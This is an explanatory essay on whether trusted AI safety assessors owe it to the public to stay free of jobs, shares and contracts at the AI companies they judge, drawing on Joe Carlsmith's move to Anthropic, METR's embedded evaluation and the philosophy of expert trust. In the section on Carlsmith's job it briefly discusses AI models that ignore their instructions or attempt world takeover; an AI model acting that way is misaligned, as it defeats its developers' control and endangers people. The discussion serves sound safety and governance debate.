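# Whether AI safety leaders have a duty to remain free to criticise the companies they assess

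## Who assesses AI companies and what it means to be free to criticise them

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder of AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. Carlsmith had led a team there that worked out what the funder should believe about AI and explained its reasoning fully enough for readers who distrusted the staff to check it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave as his main reason that the post might be where he could help most. He also put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an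 adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. People who had relied on his judgement on these questions now had to decide how much to keep relying on it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. Few outsiders can tell how dangerous the models are or how careful the staff have been, so the rest act on the word of someone who seems able to tell. An assessor is someone who publishes judgements of an AI company that others act on but cannot check. Some assessors work at universities, nonprofits or government agencies. Others work for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its claims about risk, and some, like Carlsmith, work for an AI company itself. "AI safety leaders" are the most widely trusted assessors. The dispute is over whether they owe it to the people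 who rely on them to refuse jobs, shares, contracts and favours that would silence them or bias what they say. Such a duty would be pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Why outsiders depend on assessors

Part of the difficulty of assessing AI companies is technical. Evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that such results are hard to apply to settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on evaluation, said that the results become less accurate as tests move from a single model to several agents acting together. A published score is therefore of little use to readers who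 cannot judge where else it applies.

Much of the evidence is also confidential. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had not sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold the company had set for itself. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks inside the company checking the claim. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises what METR found (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR conceded that readers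 must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Someone using only public material could reasonably have reached a different answer. The AI systems behind the acceleration are unreleased, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes, and outsiders know them only by codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3. The blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once and the rate of progress did not change, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

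Experts still disagree. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her reading came about two months after the company's denial, so the two do not flatly contradict each other, but a lay reader cannot settle the matter. Asking which experts are respectable does not help either, because choosing an expert often means choosing a side. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) sorts the public debate into several factions, including "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a populist right that distrusts the companies.

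People still have to rely on assessors when they make decisions, such as whether to work for a frontier company at all. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024), published by a nonprofit that guides people towards socially useful careers, answered that "it's complicated" and depends on the role, the work and the company. A few weeks earlier, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) had urged the same nonprofit to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies because the company, it argued, had been manipulative and reckless. A graduate who finds a job through such a board is trusting its staff's opinion of the employer, though she may not know they have one.

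To choose which safety groups to fund, donors need some idea of what AI companies' own safety work is worth. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Legislators can face a choice about the wording of a single clause. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Washington. The bill would let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary went to one particular court in the capital and proved an imminent risk, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin could not tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the year would count as imminent. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite a separate provision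 that overrides state laws. A legislator deciding whether the test is too strict needs advice from someone who understands what such a danger would look like, and most of the people who understand this best work for the companies the bill would govern.

Journalists have to decide whose account to print. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which covered Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who denied that Anthropic speaks for the AI safety community. Readers had to trust that he was in a position to say so.

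### The ties between assessors and companies

A tie is any relation to a company that could affect what an assessor believes or says. Ties of quite different kinds are common in this field:

- Salary: Carlsmith now draws his pay from one of the companies whose plans he had called inadequate.
- Equity, meaning shares or options in a company: Carlsmith expects to hold some in Anthropic, and he already owned stock in listed companies whose value follows the AI industry's. An assessor can have this tie without ever working for an AI company.
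- Business contracts: the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as the first outside evaluator to work within the company, already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- Funding: Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, whereas the nonprofits with which it is discussing similar work would use their own money.
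- Access: six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and entry to internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They could not do the same work without the company's consent.
- Board seats: Paul Christiano, one of the field's most trusted researchers, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, as 80,000 Hours (2026) notes.
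- Past employment: METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, Transformer reports.
- Friendship and marriage: Transformer doubts that one could find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a frontier company or in a fellow researcher's office. Its example of a marriage links Christiano, then a government official, to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, so that tie runs to a funder and only indirectly to any company. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's own main funder, as the publication discloses.)

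Some of these ties create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person who owes others an impartial judgement has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. Having a conflict of interest does not imply wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has one even if she rules correctly, because the parties cannot tell whether the shares influenced her and should not have to.

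### Four ways a tie can do damage

Freedom to criticise means being able to form an adverse judgement of a company, state it and be believed, without a loss that would deter a reasonable person. If an assessor keeps an adverse judgement to herself, the people who rely on her may well take her silence for approval. Researchers can also drop criticism long before anyone forbids a publication, where outsiders cannot see it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected trouble did not start the project.

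Bias affects the assessor's judgement before she decides what to say. She says what she believes, but she believes something more favourable than she would have without her tie to the company. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger in his own case, since a company may be an echo chamber and people absorb the views around them. Bias is harder to detect than silence because the person affected isn't knowingly withholding anything. It can also run against the companies. Transformer quotes researchers who worry that a tight-knit safety community is prone to over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI systems, so an assessor without a company tie may still be biased.

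An assessor may also judge soundly and speak plainly and still not be believed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was stoking alarm to obtain rules that would favour his company. Albergotti, who had covered corporate claims for years, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark was sincere, but his warnings were discounted anyway. Listeners may be right to discount what executives like Clark say, but they can be just as suspicious of any safety researcher on a company's payroll.

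False endorsement is a different kind of problem, because it can happen even when an assessor is fully free to criticise. By joining or advising a company, a respected person lends it trust that it may not have earned. Carlsmith concedes this risk and wrote his essay partly to limit it, by explaining how little of Anthropic's conduct his move should be read as endorsing. But many more people will learn that he works there than will read the essay. Albergotti reports a related complaint from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but thinks their presence makes it look acceptable for everyone else to build such systems.

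A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent the others. A contractual right to publish removes one cause of silence but does not reduce bias. Giving up shares weakens one source of bias and may persuade some doubters, but the person still has colleagues and a salary at the company, which can still point to the famous name on its staff. Disclosure may even hurt a sincere speaker by giving her opponents a reason to dismiss her. Anyone who proposes a safeguard therefore has to say which harm it is meant to prevent.

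### Legal bars, penalties and reluctance

Assessors keep quiet for different reasons, which call for different responses. Sometimes a contract forbids them to speak. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, which has the most limited of Anthropic's three levels of outside access, needs the company's permission to publish its results, according to UA.News. Departing employees have sometimes signed non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company.

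In other cases a person may lawfully speak but is penalised for it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Wiblin notes that the company later spoke of a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI was punishing criticism. The answer may hardly matter to colleagues still at the company, because people are also deterred by penalties they only expect. Balesni wrote that these colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that OpenAI would search their phones.

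A researcher may be reluctant to criticise a company even when no contract forbids it and nobody would punish her. She may soften a paragraph to spare a friend, or say nothing because she is busy and the argument would take a week. By the definition above, she remains free unless she fears a loss that would deter a reasonable person. An awkward dinner does not meet that standard, though losing most of her friends might, in a community as closely knit as the one that Transformer describes. Courts can strike down gag clauses and statutes can protect whistleblowers from dismissal, but no law can remove a researcher's reluctance to upset her friends.

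### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Some people think widely trusted assessors should stay independent by refusing any job, shareholding or contract that could silence them, bias their judgement or give others good reason to doubt it. They argue that very few people can judge a frontier AI company from outside, and that the public cannot easily replace one who joins.

Supporters of working inside a company argue that the decisions that matter happen there, and that if careful people refuse the jobs, less careful people will take them. They accept some loss of freedom and credibility in exchange for influence over what the company builds and how.

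Some people want assessors to work inside AI companies for a time as embedded evaluators, with access to non-public information, while remaining employees of an outside organisation. They argue that an assessor would then know nearly as much as an insider without depending on the company for her living.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about these positions. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains a move in almost the opposite direction from Carlsmith's, from Anthropic to METR. Benton, like Carlsmith, thinks that the companies are imposing grave risks on everyone and would welcome restraint on the pace of development. He left because he doubts that the political will for restraint can form while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". Carlsmith thinks that a person inside can also promote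 restraint, for example by helping a company to share evidence of danger. Their difference is largely about what works, and four factual questions lie behind it and behind the wider dispute:

1. Do money and colleagues bias people who are sincere? If the effect is strong, an employee's honest opinion is worth less than it appears, and a promise that she may speak freely does not restore its value.
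2. Do insiders speak out when they have something to criticise? In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied in public that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports. That a serving employee can do this is now clear; how many others hold back is not.
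3. Do safety-minded insiders change what companies do? What counts is their counterfactual influence, the difference that a person makes compared with what would have happened had someone else held the post, or nobody.
4. Are safeguards short of refusal enough? The main candidates are disclosing ties, selling or giving away shares, and recusal, which means withdrawing from a judgement in which one has a conflict of interest. If they work well, an assessor could meet her duty to those who rely on her and still take the job.

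## The case for a duty to stay independent

Carlsmith and Benton each explained his choice of employer largely by where he thought he could do most good. People who want trusted assessors to stay independent raise a different consideration. An assessor already has obligations to those who have been acting on her word, and a job or a block of shares may put her in breach of them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

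1. Other people act on the assessor's judgements of AI companies and cannot check them.
2. She knows this and benefits from it.
3. Some ties would make her judgements less reliable, and these people could not tell when or by how much.
4. Someone who knowingly benefits from such reliance owes it to the people concerned not to make herself less reliable in ways they cannot detect.
5. So she owes it to them to avoid those ties.

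Much of the support comes from philosophers who were writing about doctors, scientists and public officials. The fourth premise contains the argument's moral claim, and a critic can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, could not do it, and cannot judge an expert's evidence or may not even understand it. He argues that she can still rationally believe the claim if she has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for believing it. He also argues that she should usually not make up her own mind, because her beliefs would then be cruder and less tested. If she consults other experts, she still depends on experts.

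Hardwig makes an exception when a layperson has grounds to think that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is covering for colleagues or has given in to social pressure. She may then rationally refuse to defer. Such suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the arguments. A layperson can't do this, so she has to consider the expert's motives.

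When evidence is confidential, other experts have to take findings on trust, as laypeople do. Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning from the public version of METR's findings, so researchers elsewhere could not test the 80% estimate, however well trained they were. Hardwig found similar dependence in physics, in an article with 99 authors about an experiment that no one person could have done. But a physicist who took part expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, whereas nobody can repeat a study of a company's unreleased systems unless the company gives them access.

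Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five ways for laypeople to choose between experts who disagree: weigh each expert's arguments, count the other experts who agree with her, look at her credentials and standing, look for interests that might bias her, and check her past record. Goldman thinks the past record may be the best guide. Most people today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will see whether the astronomers were right. Some claims about AI, such as forecasts of how fast models will improve, become checkable in the same way. But people may learn whether a company's precautions would hold against a dangerous system only when those precautions fail.

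Goldman uses probabilities to show that agreement among more experts doesn't always provide more evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a hundred of them adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she was more likely to agree with the first if the claim was true than if it was false. Assessors who share an employer, a funder and a circle of friends may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent assessors.

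Goldman notes, on the other hand, that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. A donor who could never audit an evaluation can still ask who paid for it. If the evaluator takes the company's money, the donor loses one of the few signs of reliability she could check for herself.

### What an assessor owes to people who rely on her

Professionals receive power, respect, prestige and above-average incomes because they know more than most people about something important. *Toward an ethics of expertise*, a later paper by Hardwig, traces whatever special responsibilities they have to the social position that their presumed expertise gives them. A trusted AI assessor has some of these advantages. Journalists call her, legislators ask for her advice and donors pay for her research. She would lose much of this if people stopped believing her, so she can hardly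 say that their reliance has nothing to do with her.

Benefiting from someone's reliance does not by itself create a duty to her. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on her good will, and so accepting that she could do harm. Some readers treat an assessor as the neighbours treated Kant, as a useful indicator, and have no complaint if she changes. Others believe that she is trying to tell them the truth because it matters to them, and she can betray those readers.

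Baier analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives him some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if he meant well. An assessor may be tempted to overstep in a similar way, by softening a criticism because she believes that staying on good terms with the company will do more for safety in the long run. She may be right, but her readers trusted her to say what she thinks of the company. If she softens the criticism, she is managing the outcome on their behalf without telling them.

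How much an assessor owes the people who rely on her depends on what she has led them to expect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a person must take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about her conduct if they stand to lose a good deal by acting on them. If she has led them to expect something, even through negligence, she must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning can be enough. Scanlon requires her to do what they expect only if she deliberately assured them that she would, and even then a special justification can excuse her. An evaluator who advertises that she takes no money from AI companies has given such an assurance, while one who has merely published judgements that readers took to be impartial owes them care and a warning.

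An assessor who is offered a job at an AI company can avoid wronging her readers either by declining it or by making sure that they stop relying on her as they did before, which weakens the argument's conclusion. But in her Tanner Lectures, Baier called trust "easily wounded and not at all easily healed", and an assessor who spends two years at a company should not expect to resume her old role when she leaves.

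### Which ties count

Metapsychology's review of *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* quotes the standard definition of a conflict of interest, which comes from the philosopher Michael Davis. The definition starts from a person who already has to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf, so it cannot show that assessors have such an obligation. An investor who owns Anthropic shares and tells a friend over lunch that the company is careful has an interest in the matter but no conflict. An assessor with the same shares has a conflict only if she already owes her readers an impartial judgement, so the argument has to begin with trust and expectations.

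In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson separates a medical professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests such as financial gain, which tend to influence her judgement unduly. A National Academies committee that drew on Thompson's work emphasised the risk of undue influence.

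If risk is what matters, an assessor cannot clear herself by reporting that she feels unbiased. Martin and Gabard's definition, also in the Metapsychology review, covers interests that would threaten the performance of a typical person in the role, even if the particular person could resist them. How strongly ties affect sincere people has to be tested by experiment, but Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) concluded in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with an interested party easily sways judgement. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors did. Companies may pick more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap. A reader of any single favourable study could not have told whether it would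 have reached a different conclusion under another sponsor.

Disclosure solves only part of this problem. A reader who knows that an assessor owns shares in a company still does not know which of her statements the shares influenced.

*Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) revises Davis's definition to cover threats to good judgement in the broadest terms. On that definition, an old friendship or the hope of a future job could count as a conflict. Hardly anyone in AI safety would be free of conflicts, so a duty to avoid them all would require almost everyone to leave the field. The argument for independence is more plausible if it covers only ties that would influence a typical person's judgement, that the assessor could reasonably refuse, and that her audience cannot correct for. A salary from the company she assesses or a large holding of its shares qualifies.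 A friendship from university usually does not, because nobody should have to give it up.

### What a tie does to an assessor's word

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a listener can lose. Two assessors, one independent and one tied to the companies, judge whether companies' conduct is acceptable. The independent assessor calls good conduct acceptable 90% of the time and bad conduct acceptable 20% of the time. For the tied assessor, the figures are 95% and 60%. The listener starts out thinking a company is equally likely to behave well or badly.

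Goldman's method compares how likely a verdict is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. If a company is as likely to be good as bad, we can imagine 100 of each. The independent assessor passes 90 of the good companies and 20 of the bad, so 90 of the 110 she passes (82%) deserve it. The tied assessor passes 95 of the good and 60 of the bad, so only 95 of the 155 she passes (61%) deserve it.

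| | Independent assessor | Tied assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Good companies she calls acceptable | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Bad companies she calls acceptable | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Listener's confidence that conduct is good, after reassurance | 82% | 61% |
| Bad companies she criticises | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Listener's confidence that conduct is bad, after criticism | 89% | 89% |

Criticism from either assessor is equally strong evidence that a company is bad. The independent assessor criticises 80 bad companies and 10 good ones, and the tied assessor criticises 40 and 5, so the ratio is eight to one for both. With these numbers, the fact that Anthropic pays Evan Hubinger would give listeners no reason to discount his public statement that Anthropic had no plan yet. The tie does harm because the tied assessor criticises bad companies half as often, and her reassurance is weak evidence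 that a company is good.

A listener who does not know about the tie is even worse off, because the tied assessor's reassurance leaves her 82% confident when she should be 61% confident. If she knows about the tie but thinks there is only an even chance that it has affected the assessor's judgement, she should be about 70% confident. If the assessor is in fact as reliable as ever, the tie has still made the assessor's truthful reassurances considerably less convincing.

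Adding more tied assessors raises a listener's confidence only slowly. If three of them examine a company separately and all approve, the listener should be 80% confident, slightly less than after a single independent approval. The listener should be less confident still if the three work in the same building and talk to one another.

People who favour working inside a company, or visiting one as an embedded evaluator, would reject the example's assumption that both assessors see the same evidence. Inside access might let an assessor spot bad conduct that an outsider would miss. But for the reassurance of the assessor with ties to the company to be as reliable as the independent assessor's, she would have to cut the share of bad companies she passes from 60% to about 21%. The example can't show whether access would improve her judgement that much while the tie biases her towards passing the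 company.

### Elmore's argument about silence

Holly Elmore thinks that the AI safety movement's ties to AI companies already suppress a lot of criticism. Elmore founded Pause AI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and she responded to Carlsmith's move to Anthropic with the word "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the introduction to an interview with her. Several months earlier, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) had urged safety-minded employees of frontier companies to quit. She doubted that they could influence their employers, but she wrote in the comments that "the real harm" was what company jobs keep people from saying about the danger.

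Elmore described several reasons people stay silent about AI companies. Some have signed non-disclosure agreements. Some want a company to hire them one day, or want to keep cooperating with people who work at one. Others defer to their friends and the general mood, and so come to think well of the companies, or at least of Anthropic. All but the first of these reasons can affect a researcher who has never worked for an AI company, so her argument applies to many more people than her advice to quit does. She also thought it hazardous for ordinary people to invest in these companies, because investing ties a company's success to their own.

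In 2016 Elmore favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, when AI companies were small and newcomers might still have shaped their standards. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing one another.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt answered Elmore in the same discussion. He accepted that ties to companies might discourage people from speaking out, but said that anyone who deals with a powerful institution faces such incentives. His impression was that they affect people who want jobs in AI policy more than people involved with frontier companies. He thought Elmore's argument was strongest as a case for some people to keep their professional and social distance from the companies, and that it did not show everyone should. He added that working at a frontier company can give people a better platform, because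 they learn more there and outsiders can see that they have. For example, he expected a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security to influence public debate much more than the same paper from an unaffiliated group.

Elmore was unmoved because she thinks society's moral view of AI development will decide the outcome. She thinks technical papers from companies do little to change that view and may blur the simple message that nobody should train ever bigger models before knowing they will be safe. Cotton-Barratt thinks the public agreement she wants is practically out of reach unless something else shifts first, for instance towards a near-consensus among scientists, which papers like DeepMind's may help to produce. If Elmore is right, a respected critic inside a company is largely wasted, whereas on Cotton-Barratt's view such a critic may be doing some of the most useful persuading there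 is.

Neither Elmore nor Cotton-Barratt measured how many people hold back. Elmore acknowledged that she had left out much of her evidence, and Cotton-Barratt offered only his impression, so their exchange is limited evidence of the size of the effect.

Cotton-Barratt's reply also doesn't specify who should keep their distance, so every talented researcher can agree that some people should and hope that it will be someone else. The argument from reliance helps to identify them by what others have entrusted to them. A researcher whose judgement influences grants and legislation has a reason to stay out that doesn't apply to a young engineer, who can join without letting anyone down because nobody has ever acted on their opinion of OpenAI. So the premises support something close to Cotton-Barratt's position, with a principle for deciding who should keep their distance.

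### Objections to the duty

Many assessors never asked anyone to rely on them. Suppose a researcher posts her opinion of a company's safety plan on a blog, and a donor reads it and moves a million dollars. Baier notes that trust can be unwanted, or unknown to the person who receives it, and suggests that it is proper only if that person has had a chance to accept or reject it, or to warn those who trust her. The blogger had no such chance before the donor acted, so she wrongs nobody by taking a job with the company the following week. But if she learns that donors follow her blog and keeps publishing in the same tone while she negotiates a salary with the company, she has accepted their trust and is abusing it.

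People who never asked others to rely on their judgement are therefore excused if they discouraged that reliance or did not know about it. The excuse is weak for someone who has built a career on being believed. Even she, though, may only need to say at the top of each article that she is in talks with the company. That warning will not reach everyone it should, because a law on AI affects millions of people who do not know which expert advised the legislator. They depend on the legislator to have read the warning and allowed for it. An assessor should therefore take most care to warn the officials, journalists and grantmakers who pass her judgements on.

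A second complaint is that the duty places too great a burden on talented people. To stay independent, a researcher may have to give up a great deal of money, the best-equipped place to do her work and, if the supporters of joining are right, her best chance of preventing a disaster. Judges make a similar sacrifice when they give up lucrative private practice, and few people think it unfair, because judges choose the post and can leave it. But a judge knows the terms before she accepts and receives a secure salary and a pension in return, whereas an AI assessor may drift into the role on short-term grants and discover the terms only when a company makes her an offer. Donors and governments that want independent assessment have some responsibility to make it a career that people can afford.

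If independent assessors are scarce, each one who joins a company makes those who remain harder to replace. Their duty to stay independent might then seem to grow, though they have done nothing to deserve the extra burden. The people who rely on an assessor can demand that she be honest about her position, but not that she stay independent for her whole career, because she never agreed to that. If the public would be worse off without her, she has a reason to stay outside, possibly a strong one, but it is the same kind of reason as the good she might do inside a company, and she has to weigh the two.

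A critic who takes no company money may only appear independent. She may live on donations from people who like to read that the companies are reckless, and her reputation for fearlessness may depend on never approving of anything. Goldman describes a similar bias across whole disciplines, whose members may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to improve their funding prospects. Novices find this bias especially hard to detect because the experts they would consult share it.

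The earlier calculation also counts against such a critic. Suppose she calls good conduct acceptable only 50% of the time and bad conduct 5%. Her criticism then raises a listener's confidence that conduct is bad to 66%, compared with 89% for either of the other assessors. Her rare approval is more informative than theirs, raising confidence that conduct is good to 91%. People who rely on her criticism without knowing her habits are misled, just like people who rely on a company employee's reassurance.

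Defenders of the duty should concede all of this, because it follows from their own premises. An assessor owes her readers a reliable judgement, and refusing company money is one means to that end. She has the same reason to be wary of a funder who wants alarm, or of an audience that will abandon her if she praises anyone. But the objection gives her no reason to take a company salary as well. A salary might bias her towards approval and happen to offset a bias towards alarm, but her readers would not know the size of either bias, so they could not tell how far to trust her judgement.

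### How strong the duty is

An absolute duty would forbid an assessor to take a disqualifying tie, whatever the consequences. Suppose a company is about to release a system with a dangerous flaw that only one outside researcher understands, and the company will show its code only to employees. The duty would forbid her to sign even a one-month contract, though the people who rely on her would presumably want her to sign it and tell them she had. Nothing in the premises supports such a rigid rule.

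Conflict-of-interest ethics is not usually absolute either. CEBE's *Conflict of Interest*, an entry in an encyclopedia of business ethics, gives the standard advice, which is to avoid conflicts where possible, and otherwise to disclose them and, if possible, withdraw from the decision. Fung and Thompson, who write about public officials, warn that rules can miss dangerous cases and can also treat harmless ones as conflicts. The second mistake typically happens because rule-makers discount the harm a prohibition does.

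Elmore's view is better described as a pro tanto duty than an absolute one, although she sounds like an absolutist. She once favoured sending people into OpenAI and changed her mind when she thought the facts had changed. She now calls the loss of criticism "unacceptably high", which means she has weighed it against something. On this reading, she judges that nothing a safety-minded employee could achieve at present outweighs the duty, and someone who accepts the duty can dispute that judgement.

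For many people, staying independent is admirable but not a duty, like giving away half one's income, because nobody is wronged if they don't do it. This is true of an engineer on whom nobody relies, and of an assessor who has told her audience clearly that she is giving up the role. But an assessor does wrong people if she goes on accepting their trust after taking on a tie they would want to know about. A donor who gave a million dollars on her word, and then learned that she held options in the company she had praised, would have a complaint against her personally, which the donor would not have if she had merely failed to do something admirable.

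The premises therefore support a pro tanto duty, which an assessor can satisfy either by refusing the tie or by openly giving up the role. The duty is stronger when more people rely on her, when they stand to lose more, and when she has encouraged them to think she is impartial. An explicit promise of independence makes it much stronger, because warning them is no longer enough.

By this standard, Carlsmith did much of what he owed when he published his reasons for joining Anthropic and his reservations. Anyone who read them was warned to treat his statements about the company differently after he joined. The public may have lost one of its better independent judges of AI companies. People can reasonably regret that, but they can't say he broke a duty to them.

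## The case for taking a position inside a company

People who favour working inside a company think that only insiders can do some of the work that reduces the danger, and that this can justify losing an independent judge. They disagree about how much of that work there is and who should give up independence to do it.

### The job Carlsmith took

Carlsmith was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to find out first-hand. His job is to help write the constitution, or model spec, that describes how Claude should behave. Outsiders can criticise such a document, but the company decides what goes into it. He considers the task an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge, and thinks his background suits him to it.

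Carlsmith admits that there is a serious argument against the importance of this work. The worst danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. Forbidding a model to take over the world takes one sentence, and the hard part is getting it to obey. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument, but he thinks a model could also do catastrophic harm while following its instructions, like the magic that gave King Midas exactly what he asked for. Models can also behave in many ways between obedience and defiance, and the document's content may affect how well the company can train a model to follow it. The document matters for other dangers too, such as people using AI to seize power.

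These replies show that the job is worth doing, but whether Carlsmith should have taken it depends on what he would have done otherwise. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about this, and that he won't explain his thinking on it. Readers can check his argument about Anthropic, but not how he compared the job with his alternatives.

His second motive was to learn. He had written about AI development from a distance for years and was finishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend). At Anthropic he could find out what he had missed and work with some of the people most likely to put such a plan into practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

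### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Many people who fear AI think nobody should work for a company that builds it, and he accepts that Anthropic intensifies the race between developers and leaves less time to prepare. But he thinks a frontier company is unusually able to study its own models for signs of danger and publish what it finds, set standards for the industry, and argue for regulation with first-hand knowledge. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

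He points out a weakness in that thought experiment: one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026), which was one of the things he had hoped it would do. But a company loses little by proposing a pause that binds it only if its rivals agree, so the proposal doesn't show how Anthropic would behave when restraint would hurt its business.

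Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic doesn't depend on the company being good overall. He grants that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. A particular job can still do more good than harm, though anyone who thinks theirs does should allow for bias. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle in general whether it is permissible to work for a harmful institution even when the results are good. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do such work, among them Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic. An intuition about people he knows won't persuade a critic who thinks the whole field is too close to the companies.

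Another objection is that the world most needs restraint on AI development, and that people can promote it better from outside because the companies will resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks the field should not rely on it alone, since most forms of restraint only provide time for someone to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks that insiders can promote restraint too, as his disagreement with Benton showed.

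Carlsmith concedes the most on the concentration of talent. Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make the rest of the field less willing to criticise the company. He thinks this concern is real and that he adds to the problem by joining. His only reply is that his kind of work is notably better done at Anthropic and that it helps to have colleagues with the same focus. This is a large concession for anyone who cares mainly about whether the field can still criticise Anthropic.

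### What Carlsmith may say in public

The risk to his public writing was one of Carlsmith's main worries about the move, and he agreed terms with Anthropic beforehand:

- **With the company's sign-off:** public writing that is specifically about his work at Anthropic, such as his work on Claude's model spec.
- **Without sign-off:** everything else, including writing about AI, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and not for Anthropic or with the approval of its communications staff.
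- **Informally:** he keeps the communications staff up to date on the AI-related writing he is planning.

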